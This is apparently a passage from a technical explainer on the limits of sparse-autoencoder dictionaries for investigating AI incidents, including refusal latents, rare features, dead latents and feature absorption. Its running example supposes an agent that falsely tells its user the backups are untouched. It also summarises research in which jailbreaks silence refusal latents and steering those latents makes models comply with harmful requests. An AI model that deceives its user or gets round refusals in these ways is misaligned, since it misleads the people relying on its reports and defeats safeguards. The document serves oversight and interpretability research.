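It also matters a lot whether one latent carries the feature or many latents share it. Galichin and colleagues controlled refusal with 64 latents, but their best single latent was almost unrelated to refusal. The dictionary contained enough of refusal to be useful, but it was spread across too many latents for anyone to notice it on a list.

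Such spreading can produce a null result. Suppose the agent's concealment signal has strength 2.0. If one latent has exactly the direction of concealment, it receives an input of 2.0. If 32 latents at right angles to one another share the direction equally, each receives 2.0/√32, or about 0.35. That is below the JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, so all 32 output zero. If some are already active for other reasons, concealment changes each of their values by 0.35. An investigator could detect that shift by averaging over many matched prompts but would struggle to see it in one transcript.

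The persona dictionary also had the advantage of size, with 64 times as many latents as the Qwen dictionaries and 340 times as much training text. Its subject was also better covered by web text. Fiction and journalism are full of villains, so a dictionary trained on them is likely to devote latents to villainy, but web text rarely contains an assistant declining a request. The concealment in the backups case is harder to predict. People often hide things in novels and court reports, but an assistant giving its user a false status report is a much narrower event. A web-text dictionary might have a broad latent for secrecy, like the broad latent for harm that the Qwen team found.

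Finally, the successful searches relied on information that an incident investigator may not have. Galichin and colleagues had sets of harmful and harmless requests to contrast. Wang and colleagues had the same model before and after a short fine-tuning run, a known behaviour to explain, and prompts that reproduced it easily. They call this "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario" and expect that longer fine-tuning might need other tools. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, but they still needed the earlier version of the model. An investigator who has only the deployed agent and one bad transcript has less to work with, so a null result is weaker evidence.

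### Making a dictionary for chat

If the problem was a lack of chat data, the obvious remedy is to add it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of doing so. Their group had already released some SAEs for chat models in Gemma Scope, but had trained them on web text formatted as user prompts, with no rollouts (responses written by the model itself). They suspected these SAEs had missed features specific to chat.

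New SAEs trained from scratch on chat data only, and existing SAEs fine-tuned on chat data, both had latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts better than those of the original SAEs. The test included prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. These results agree with the Qwen experiment, but a linear probe on the raw activations did better than all of the SAEs.

Changes to the fine-tuning recipe had little effect on probing results. They were similar whether fine-tuning started from the base-model SAE or the chat-model SAE, and whether or not the original training was shortened to keep the total number of steps the same. Smith and colleagues also tried resampling, resetting a proportion of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, because a trained SAE's latents might all be already in use, with none free to learn about chat. Resampling made no significant difference to the probes,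 and it made the latents harder to interpret, perhaps because the short fine-tuning run left the new latents less well trained than the ones they replaced. Even adding the probe's own refusal prompts to the training mixture had no clear effect.

Smith and colleagues recommend the option that needs the least compute, fine-tuning an SAE trained on pre-training data on a little chat data. They found no clear difference between the training recipes, but say their setup may have been too noisy to show one. Their conclusion also depended on including rollouts in some form. The Qwen team, by contrast, found that even an SAE trained only on users' instructions reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE did. That direction comes from the end of the user's message, before the model has written anything, so it is a poor test of whether rollouts matter. This limits what the result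 can tell us about the backups case, where the agent wrote the suspicious sentence.

### Jailbreak prompts

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied public base-model SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected the ten latents in each layer closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution to pick, across all layers, the 20 with the most influence on each prompt. Multiplying the values of those 20 latents by a negative number made the models comply with harmful requests. Because they chose the latents on the same prompts they tested, the result shows that the dictionaries contain latents that affect refusal, but not how well the chosen latents would work on new prompts.

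The selection step was essential for Gemma. When Yeo and colleagues skipped it and relied on attribution alone, the top latents often concerned creativity or programming syntax, and changing them did little to stop refusals. The dictionary did contain the relevant latents, but finding them required the refusal direction. An investigator looking into a false report about backups has no equivalent direction unless somebody first builds one from labelled examples.

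To examine how jailbreaks work, they also collected disguised harmful requests that had succeeded against each model, asked GPT-4o to restate them in plainly harmful terms, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The refusal latents were 73% weaker on the disguised version in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. For disguised requests that the models had refused, the drops were only 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

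A successful jailbreak works partly by making some latents go quiet, so an investigator who lists only the active latents will miss them. Finding them requires comparing the incident with a similar prompt that the model refused. A latent may also be quiet because the dictionary copes badly with strangely worded text. The failed jailbreaks are evidence against this explanation, because their wording was also disguised and their refusal latents barely weakened. They don't rule it out, since the successful prompts may have been worded more strangely.

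Yeo and colleagues also measured how well the Gemma dictionaries fitted these inputs, by fine-tuning copies of them on chat data and comparing the two versions at five layers. On responses that Gemma had written, the model's own prediction loss was 0.30. Replacing the activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss to between 0.42 and 0.48, while the fine-tuned dictionary's reconstruction raised it to between 0.32 and 0.34. The usual summary statistic, "loss recovered", barely reflects this difference. It was already 0.98 or 0.99 before fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to deleting the activation and 1 to matching the original model.

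The cosine similarity between the true refusal direction and the rebuilt one rose from 0.86 to 0.98. This cut the share of the true direction's squared length at right angles to the rebuilt one from 26% to 4%, though Yeo and colleagues describe the change as slightly higher fidelity. Galichin and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.51 for the same model, but they used a different dictionary and rebuilt the direction from only 64 latents. Yeo and colleagues used the full reconstruction, which can be accurate even when no small set of latents is.

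A high loss recovered does not show that a dictionary fits a jailbreak prompt. On harmful prompts, the base dictionary's score reached 1.10 at one layer, meaning that Gemma predicted the prompts better from the reconstruction than from its own activations. Even with its own activations, Gemma predicted these prompts badly, with a loss of 5.6 compared with 2.9 on web text. This may be because chat fine-tuning trains a model to answer users and gives it little practice at predicting what they type.

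### Agent transcripts, long contexts and reasoning

None of these experiments ran a dictionary on the transcript of a language agent. Galichin and colleagues say they have yet to test tool use and reasoning. The texts were also short compared with agent transcripts. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on passages of 1,024 tokens, the Qwen team evaluated theirs on passages of 2,048, and Yeo and colleagues limited Gemma's responses to 256. After an hour of reading files and running commands, an agent may be tens of thousands of tokens into its context when it writes the sentence under investigation. An investigator can't tell from these results whether a latent behaves the same way that far in.

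Parts of an agent transcript may be familiar to a web-text dictionary, since shell commands, error messages and file listings all appear in code and technical writing posted online. But if agent training creates features that the base model lacks, a base-model dictionary could not contain latents for them. Galichin and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. Siddharth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary (a crosscoder) on a base model and its fine-tuned version together, and found concepts specific to the fine-tuned model, including tool usage and apologies. Ward and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and starts again. They found that the base model already had a direction for it, which reasoning training amplified. With only two cases to go on, we can only guess that a web-text dictionary is more likely to cover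 a model's reasoning than the way it handles tools.

The open releases have moved towards chat. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes Google's suite for Gemma 3, which covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input. Each SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version, an approach Smith and colleagues had recommended, and Google DeepMind (2025) presents these counterparts as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour. Someone investigating a Gemma 3 chatbot therefore no longer has to rely on a dictionary trained only on web text. The chat SAEs also help with investigating Gemma 3 agents, but ordinary conversation still differs considerably from a long session of commands and tool output.

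A dictionary can also be trained on the agent's own activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes MIND, a system that does this for a robot policy, the network that turns an instruction and camera images into movements. Its SAE learns from recorded episodes, including failures. All positions in the input share one dictionary, but MIND keeps the readings from instruction words, image patches and actions separate, on the grounds that where a latent is active is part of what it means. Similarly, a latent for secrecy would mean something different on a file that an agent had opened than on the agent's final message to its user.

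The design also makes the dictionary several times larger than the activation, to leave latents for the words and actions, because most of the vectors in a camera frame belong to image patches. An agent's transcript can be just as lopsided, with thousands of tokens of logs and file contents for every sentence the agent writes. An SAE trained on raw transcripts could use most of its latents on the logs and have none for sentences like the agent's statement that the backups were untouched.

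## Why are some rare features never learned?

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, probably far fewer than the concepts a large language model represents, so some concepts get no latent. The training loss favours giving latents to concepts that are common or make up a large part of the activation.

### What it costs to leave a concept out

Suppose concept *i* is present on a fraction *pᵢ* of tokens and adds a vector of length *sᵢ* to the activation each time. If no latent covers it, the dictionary loses *sᵢ²* of squared error on each of those tokens, or *pᵢsᵢ²* per token on average. A latent that reproduced the concept exactly would remove this error but would incur the L0 penalty λ whenever it was active. The net gain from including the concept is:

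$$\text{gain}_i = p_i\,(s_i^2 - \lambda)$$

Rarity matters because latents are scarce, so concepts compete for them on total gain. With unlimited latents and unlimited training text, any concept with a squared length above λ would get a latent, however small *pᵢ* was.

The Qwen dictionaries in the previous section were trained on 400 million tokens. In a hypothetical dictionary trained on that much text, the squared error averages 20 per token, a fifth of the variance of 100. Two concepts each make a contribution of length 2, so omitting either one adds 4 to the squared error on every token where it appears.

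| Concept appears on | Appearances in training | Average cost of omission per token | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.0004 | 1 part in 50,000 |
| 1 token in 10 million | 40 | 0.0000004 | 1 part in 50 million |

For omitting the rare concept to raise the loss as much as omitting the common one, its contribution would have to be about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000), or 63. But with a variance of 100, activations typically lie only about 10 from their mean. Even if the rare concept made up that entire distance on its 40 tokens, omitting it would raise the loss by 0.00001 per token, a fortieth of what omitting the common one would add. A concept can therefore dominate the activation when an agent misbehaves, even though omitting it barely raises the dictionary's training loss.

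Training also has to find the concept's direction from only 40 appearances. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on each token only once. They reasoned that if an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, adding latents requires a proportional increase in training text.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, made the competition for latents into a mathematical model. The expected loss is a sum over features:

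$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of latents assigned to feature *i*, *Lᵢ* is the loss that remains on that feature, and *N* is the size of the dictionary. In the simplest case, every feature has the same size, with a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the *N* most common features and none to the rest, so a larger dictionary also covers rarer features. The model assumes that each latent responds to a single feature and that the directions of different features are at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions.

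### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues checked how closely real dictionaries follow this pattern. For each concept in a family, such as the chemical elements, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists would not have counted for Richard Feynman, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

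Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary of 34 million latents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since they would have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth or lower on the prompt.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examined which concepts had latents by taking 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and counting how often each name occurred in text resembling the dictionary's training data. Common elements nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across the categories, and consistently a little below one divided by the number of latents that were not dead. The last column below applies that finding to each dictionary.

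| Latents | Dead | Alive | Even chance of a latent at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, rising smoothly from rare concepts to common ones. The threshold is therefore gradual, and some concepts below it do get latents. The researchers speculate that the pattern reflects Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. A dictionary that covers the *N* most common concepts would then stop at a frequency proportional to 1/*N*.

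Scaling Monosemanticity gives a rule of thumb that a concept seen once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. By that rule, the concept in the first table, at one token in ten million, would have roughly an even chance of being learned in the largest Sonnet dictionary. It would have almost no chance in a dictionary of 32,768 latents like Qwen's, where the threshold would be about one token in 33,000. The Qwen estimate extrapolates the rule to a much smaller model and dictionary, but it fits the Qwen team's finding of a latent for mentions of harm and none for refusal.

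The analysis has two weaknesses that matter to an investigator. First, it used concepts that a single unambiguous word can name, and it counted those words with a plain text search, which confuses the element lead with the verb. Concealment in a status report has no such word. Second, the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a rare concept might have no latent because it was rare in the dictionary's training text, or because it was rare in Sonnet's and Sonnet represents it only faintly. The London boroughs show that Sonnet can know things its dictionary lacks, but they don't separate these two causes.

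Templeton and colleagues also point out that a concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of broader latents. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

### Dead latents

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive.

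The sparsity penalty is one cause of latent death. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the L1 penalty kills off latents before they have found a useful direction. Under plain ReLU, a latent with a value of zero on every token receives no gradient, so training cannot revive it. Latents starting to align with a rare concept are probably at particular risk, because they get a useful correction only when the concept appears, while the penalty pushes them down every time they are weakly active on anything else.

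The usual test counts a latent as dead if it is never active in a sample of tokens, so it can also misclassify a good latent. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens. A perfect latent for a concept that appears once in ten million tokens would have a 37% chance of never being active in that sample. For a concept ten times rarer, the chance is 90%. Some of the "dead" latents in a large dictionary may therefore be working latents for rare concepts, and software that hides dead latents from an investigator would hide these too. Even if the software kept them, a language model could hardly label them without text that activates them.

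Some later training methods leave few dead latents even in very large dictionaries. An investigator should look up how many latents are dead in the dictionary in use, and the size of the sample used to count them.

### Latents that go to common structure

Some alive latents in a larger dictionary refine existing concepts instead of representing new ones. In the Sonnet dictionaries, a single latent for San Francisco in the smallest became two narrower latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The same region of the larger dictionaries also contained latents about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites research that makes the same distinction between novel latents, which capture information the smaller dictionary missed, and reconstruction latents, which refine what it already captured.

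Michaud and colleagues studied how SAEs could fail to learn rare features because of feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously along several dimensions, so that no single direction captures them. They trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the SAEs could keep lowering the loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a shorter arc. If a very common feature has this shape, adding another latent to its circle may reduce the total loss by more than adding a first latent for a rare feature.

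The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i* to the power −(1 + α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n* to the power −β when *n* latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as:

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would find only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved like a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

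Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in this bad regime, but their results are mild evidence against it. The low value of β came from hollow spheres, on which the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, as it does for some features of real language models, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension, leaving the rest of the dictionary free for other features. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, they also found few of the near-duplicate directions that heavy covering of a manifold would produce.

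Their estimate of α seems doubtful too. They measured how quickly activity falls from the most active latent to the less active ones in some Gemma Scope SAEs, got exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and interpreted these as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. Under the definition above, those exponents would make α negative, which is in the harmless regime. They also give a speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. An investigator can't assume that a dictionary twice as large covers twice as many concepts, but little evidence so far points to a collapse like the simulated one.

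Larger dictionaries may have another drawback. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on two image models, using pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was striped. Larger dictionaries matched human labels for the attributes better, but when the attribute changed, the matched latents tended to respond less reliably than in dictionaries of moderate size. If language models behave the same way, a larger dictionary would be more likely to contain a relevant latent, but that latent would be less likely to activate when it should.

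### The luck of one training run

An SAE's random initialization affects which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each latent in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's. Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

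Many of the unshared latents were readable. One Pythia dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the latent's description predicted its activity well. The nearest latent in the other run's dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Someone searching only that second dictionary for the country names would have found no latent for them.

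Training several dictionaries helps, but two or three extra runs would still leave many possible latents unseen. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, and about 35% of latents were missing from all of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of those runs, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight, so some latents evidently recur in nearly every run while others almost never do. Public dictionaries may offer even less variety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same seed, so a concept missing from several of those dictionaries does not count as several independent misses.

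Rarity partly explains why a dictionary misses a feature. The most frequently active latents appeared in all nine dictionaries, and the least frequently active appeared in only one. Between those extremes, many unshared latents were active more often than latents common to every run. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

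The second run may describe the same part of the activation with different latents, so it doesn't follow that any one dictionary is missing 70% of the concepts in Llama. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. An investigator looking for a particular kind of latent can still fail to find it because of the random seed.

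The problem may affect which latents switch on for an input, as well as which latents a dictionary contains. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while switching on different latents for the same input. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist. The paper also proposes changes to TopK training that made runs agree more closely.

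### Adding biology to the training text

An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) comes closer to isolating frequency as the cause. Even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the most important latent for recognising harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, such as making a virus better at evading defences. Another important one responded to the dispersal of viral particles.

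Since Sonnet itself had not changed, the finer distinctions must already have been in its activations. Only the dictionary's training data differed, which helps to distinguish the two causes that the feature-completeness analysis did not separate. The evidence is still thin, because the comparison rests on a few latents and does not show how much extra text a concept needs. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

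In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to spot harmful biology prompts from the values of the latents. Dictionaries trained with extra biology text did better on every test set except the one labelled "human". That exception weakens the result, because all the other sets were synthetic, like the added text. As the previous section described, Smith and colleagues saw no clear benefit from adding refusal prompts to a dictionary's training mixture. Their test used probes, which can draw on many latents at once and so may not need one dedicated to refusal.

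*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes a related remedy, specialised SAEs trained to represent the rare concepts of a particular domain.

### Rare concepts in an incident

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the backups investigation concerns a narrower concept, an assistant's false status report to its user. Suppose that concept appears on one token in 100 million of the dictionary's training text. It would then appear about four times in 400 million tokens, and by the rule of thumb the dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents for an even chance of covering it, roughly eight times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. The probability that the dictionary contains a latent for the concept would be close to zero, instead of the 0.6 assumed in the four-step calculation of detection power, and failing to find one would provide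 almost no evidence about whether the agent lied.

The figure of one in 100 million is invented, and the real frequency would be hard to measure because no search string picks out false status reports. An investigator could have a language model read a sample of the training text, but at one in 100 million it would have to read a billion tokens to find about ten examples.

Adding examples is probably easier than counting them. If 1% of a new dictionary's training text were agent transcripts in which one token in 1,000 carried the concept, the concept's overall frequency would be one in 100,000. By the same rule, about 100,000 alive latents would then give it an even chance of being learned. Writing such transcripts requires a specific suspicion, like the one about the backups, so the method can't help with a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

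Synthetic transcripts introduce their own errors. In the biology data of Bricken and colleagues, requests for academic formatting happened to occur with harmless prompts. When they appended such requests to 300 harmful prompts, their classifiers rated almost all the prompts harmless, whether they used latents or raw activations. Invented transcripts of lying agents could share a similar quirk of style, and the new dictionary might devote a latent to it.

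The trigger of an incident can also be a rare combination of common things. An instruction to protect some files, a nearly full disk and a tool that deletes folders may each have a latent in the dictionary, even if all three almost never occur together in web text. In that case, an investigator who searches for one latent that represents the whole situation will find nothing.

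## Why does a general latent fall silent on some of its own cases?

Even a correctly labelled latent for a concept can fail to fire on clear cases of it because a more specific latent fires instead. This is called feature absorption, and training encourages it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two.

### One latent instead of two

Suppose a model represents deception and phishing with perpendicular unit vectors *a* and *b*. Phishing is always deceptive, so *b* appears only with *a*. The activation is *a* on other kinds of deception and *a* + *b* on a phishing email. The table compares two dictionaries that use ReLU and no bias.

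| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent: encoder, decoder | *a*, *a* | *a* − *b*, *a* |
| Specific latent: encoder, decoder | *b*, *b* | √2 *b*, (*a* + *b*)/√2 |
| Values on *a* (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Values on *a* + *b* (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |
| Reconstruction of *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* |
| L0 on *a* + *b* | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on *a* + *b* | 2 | 1.41 |

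In the right-hand column, the general latent's encoder subtracts the phishing direction. On a phishing email its output is (*a* − *b*)·(*a* + *b*) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not activate. The specific latent supplies the deception direction instead, because its decoder now includes it. The general latent still activates correctly on every other kind of deception, so someone looking at its strongest examples would still label it "deception".

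Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so absorption can occur without any reconstruction error, and checking that error can't reveal it. The sparsity penalty is the only part of the loss that differs between the two columns, and it is lower with absorption on every phishing token.

Absorption also requires a latent for phishing. In a dictionary too small to have one, the general latent would stay active on phishing emails and *b* would remain in the error. Enlarging a dictionary to cover rarer concepts, as the previous section suggested, therefore adds specific latents that can keep the general ones from activating on some of their own cases.

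Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved a version of this result for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. Their general encoder is *a* − δ*b* and their specific decoder is *b* + δ*a*. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while L1 on *a* + *b* falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Their total reaches 1 instead of 1.41 because they let the specific decoder grow longer than one unit, whereas SAE training usually holds decoder directions at unit length. With that restriction, the total is:

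$$L_1(\delta) = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This also falls steadily as δ rises, so the conclusion still holds, though the saving is smaller. The proof assumes that the specific feature never appears without the general one and that both always have the same strength.

To see what happens when features vary more, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one appeared only alongside another, the general latent went silent on the shared cases, as in the table above. When the general feature's strength varied a little, the result was partial absorption:

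| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent has a fixed mixture of the two directions, so it can't adjust one without the other. The general latent supplies the small correction that remains. An investigator who sorted latents by strength would probably overlook a value of 0.22, and a JumpReLU threshold might set it to zero.

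Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on shared cases. TopK-style training also produced absorption, because leaving out one of a fixed number of latents makes room for another that reconstructs something else.

### The word "short"

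Measuring absorption in a real model requires a concept whose presence researchers can check independently, and Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and stopped before the answer for the last word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then found the latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries whose encoder was closest to each probe.

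Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but no dictionary's latents matched the probes. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision (when the latent was active, the word usually had that letter) but low recall (the latent was silent on many words with that letter), which makes a null result less reliable. Dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall.

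One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. It was active on the other S-words in a sample prompt but not on "short", which the model could spell and a probe for S-words classified correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" was active instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied about as much of the S direction as the main latent did on other words.

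Ablation confirmed that the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared.

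To measure how often this happens, they collected words that the probe got right while every main latent for the letter was silent. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had the largest ablation effect, exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0, and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe got right. The cosine cut-off is a weak filter, since two random directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of around ±0.02, so the selection depends mainly on the ablation criteria.

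Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for two other small models. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the measure ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is still weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating at the original word has no effect.

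### Comparing designs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced ablation with arithmetic so that they could measure absorption at any layer. For each word, their method adds up how much of the probe's direction *p* comes from the main latents (*M*) and how much from other latents (*A*). Latent *i* contributes *fᵢ*(*dᵢ*·*p*), its value multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the probe. If the main latents supply less of *p* than the activation contains, the score is:

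$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise it is zero. The final figure is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. With δ = 0.5 in the phishing example, the general latent and the specific latent each supply half of the deception direction, so the score is 0.5. The earlier measure would be zero here because the general latent isn't silent.

The new measure has its own weakness. With the settings that Karvonen and colleagues published, any latent with a positive overlap counts as absorbing, even if it overlaps with the probe only by accident. Some of the measured absorption could therefore be interference between unrelated latents. But interference can't easily explain the main trend, lower absorption at higher L0, because a higher L0 gives more latents a chance to overlap by accident.

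The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. In Gemma-2-2B, every other design had less absorption than the original ReLU recipe. Better reconstruction didn't reliably mean less absorption. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best scores overall. An investigator who picked the dictionary with the highest explained variance would usually not have chosen a Matryoshka SAE.

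### What Matryoshka dictionaries cost

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries nested inside one another like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds the errors of every nested dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

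Here *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. A further term, omitted here, keeps latents from dying.

In the phishing example, suppose the deception latent is in the smallest dictionary and the phishing latent is only in larger ones. If the deception latent is active on a phishing email, the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct only *b*, for a squared error of 1. If absorption has silenced the deception latent, the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct both directions, for an error of 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it also adds error in every nested dictionary that lacks the phishing latent. If both latents are in the smallest dictionary, the nested loss does not discourage absorption.

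On the first-letter task, with an average L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary that used BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the average number of active latents over a batch. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard one, and took about 50% longer to train. Those drawbacks are worth accepting in an investigation that depends on whether a general latent is silent. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200. In the smaller model Pythia-160M, the benchmark's concept-based scores followed substantially different patterns, perhaps because a model that small represents spelling less well.

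Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that nesting doesn't fully solve the problem, because latents can still be redundant or mix several concepts, and different training runs can produce different ones. They trained a Matryoshka SAE seven times in succession, each time keeping the encoder directions that mattered most to the model's predictions, and built new dictionaries around the final 197. These had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on the one layer tested. The seven runs used 500 million tokens, and at the lowest L0 values the latents became much harder for a language model to describe. An investigator would be more likely to find a relevant latent active, but less able to recognise it.

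Raising L0 is the simplest remedy, but it lowers precision. Latents in dictionaries with a higher L0 miss fewer cases but are active on more irrelevant ones, which raises both the detection power and the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule.

### Recall when the true features are known

Tests on real models can measure recall only for concepts that a probe can identify. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this limit by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to family trees, in which a child feature can appear only when its parent does, just as phishing appears only with deception. The features also overlap about as much as the researchers estimate a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

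Researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the true feature with the closest direction, and checked whether the two were active on the same samples. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974 and a recall of 0.968, so the dictionaries lost some of the information in the activations.

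A latent with an F1 of 0.88 has a recall of at least 0.79, which is what its recall would be if its precision were perfect. Even an above-average design could leave a typical latent silent on up to about a fifth of its cases, and individual latents could be worse. SynthSAEBench doesn't show how many of these misses come from absorption. Another likely cause is that features sometimes appear weakly, which makes them hard to tell apart from interference. The benchmark also reproduced the trade-off that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma Scope, with recall rising and precision falling as L0 increased.

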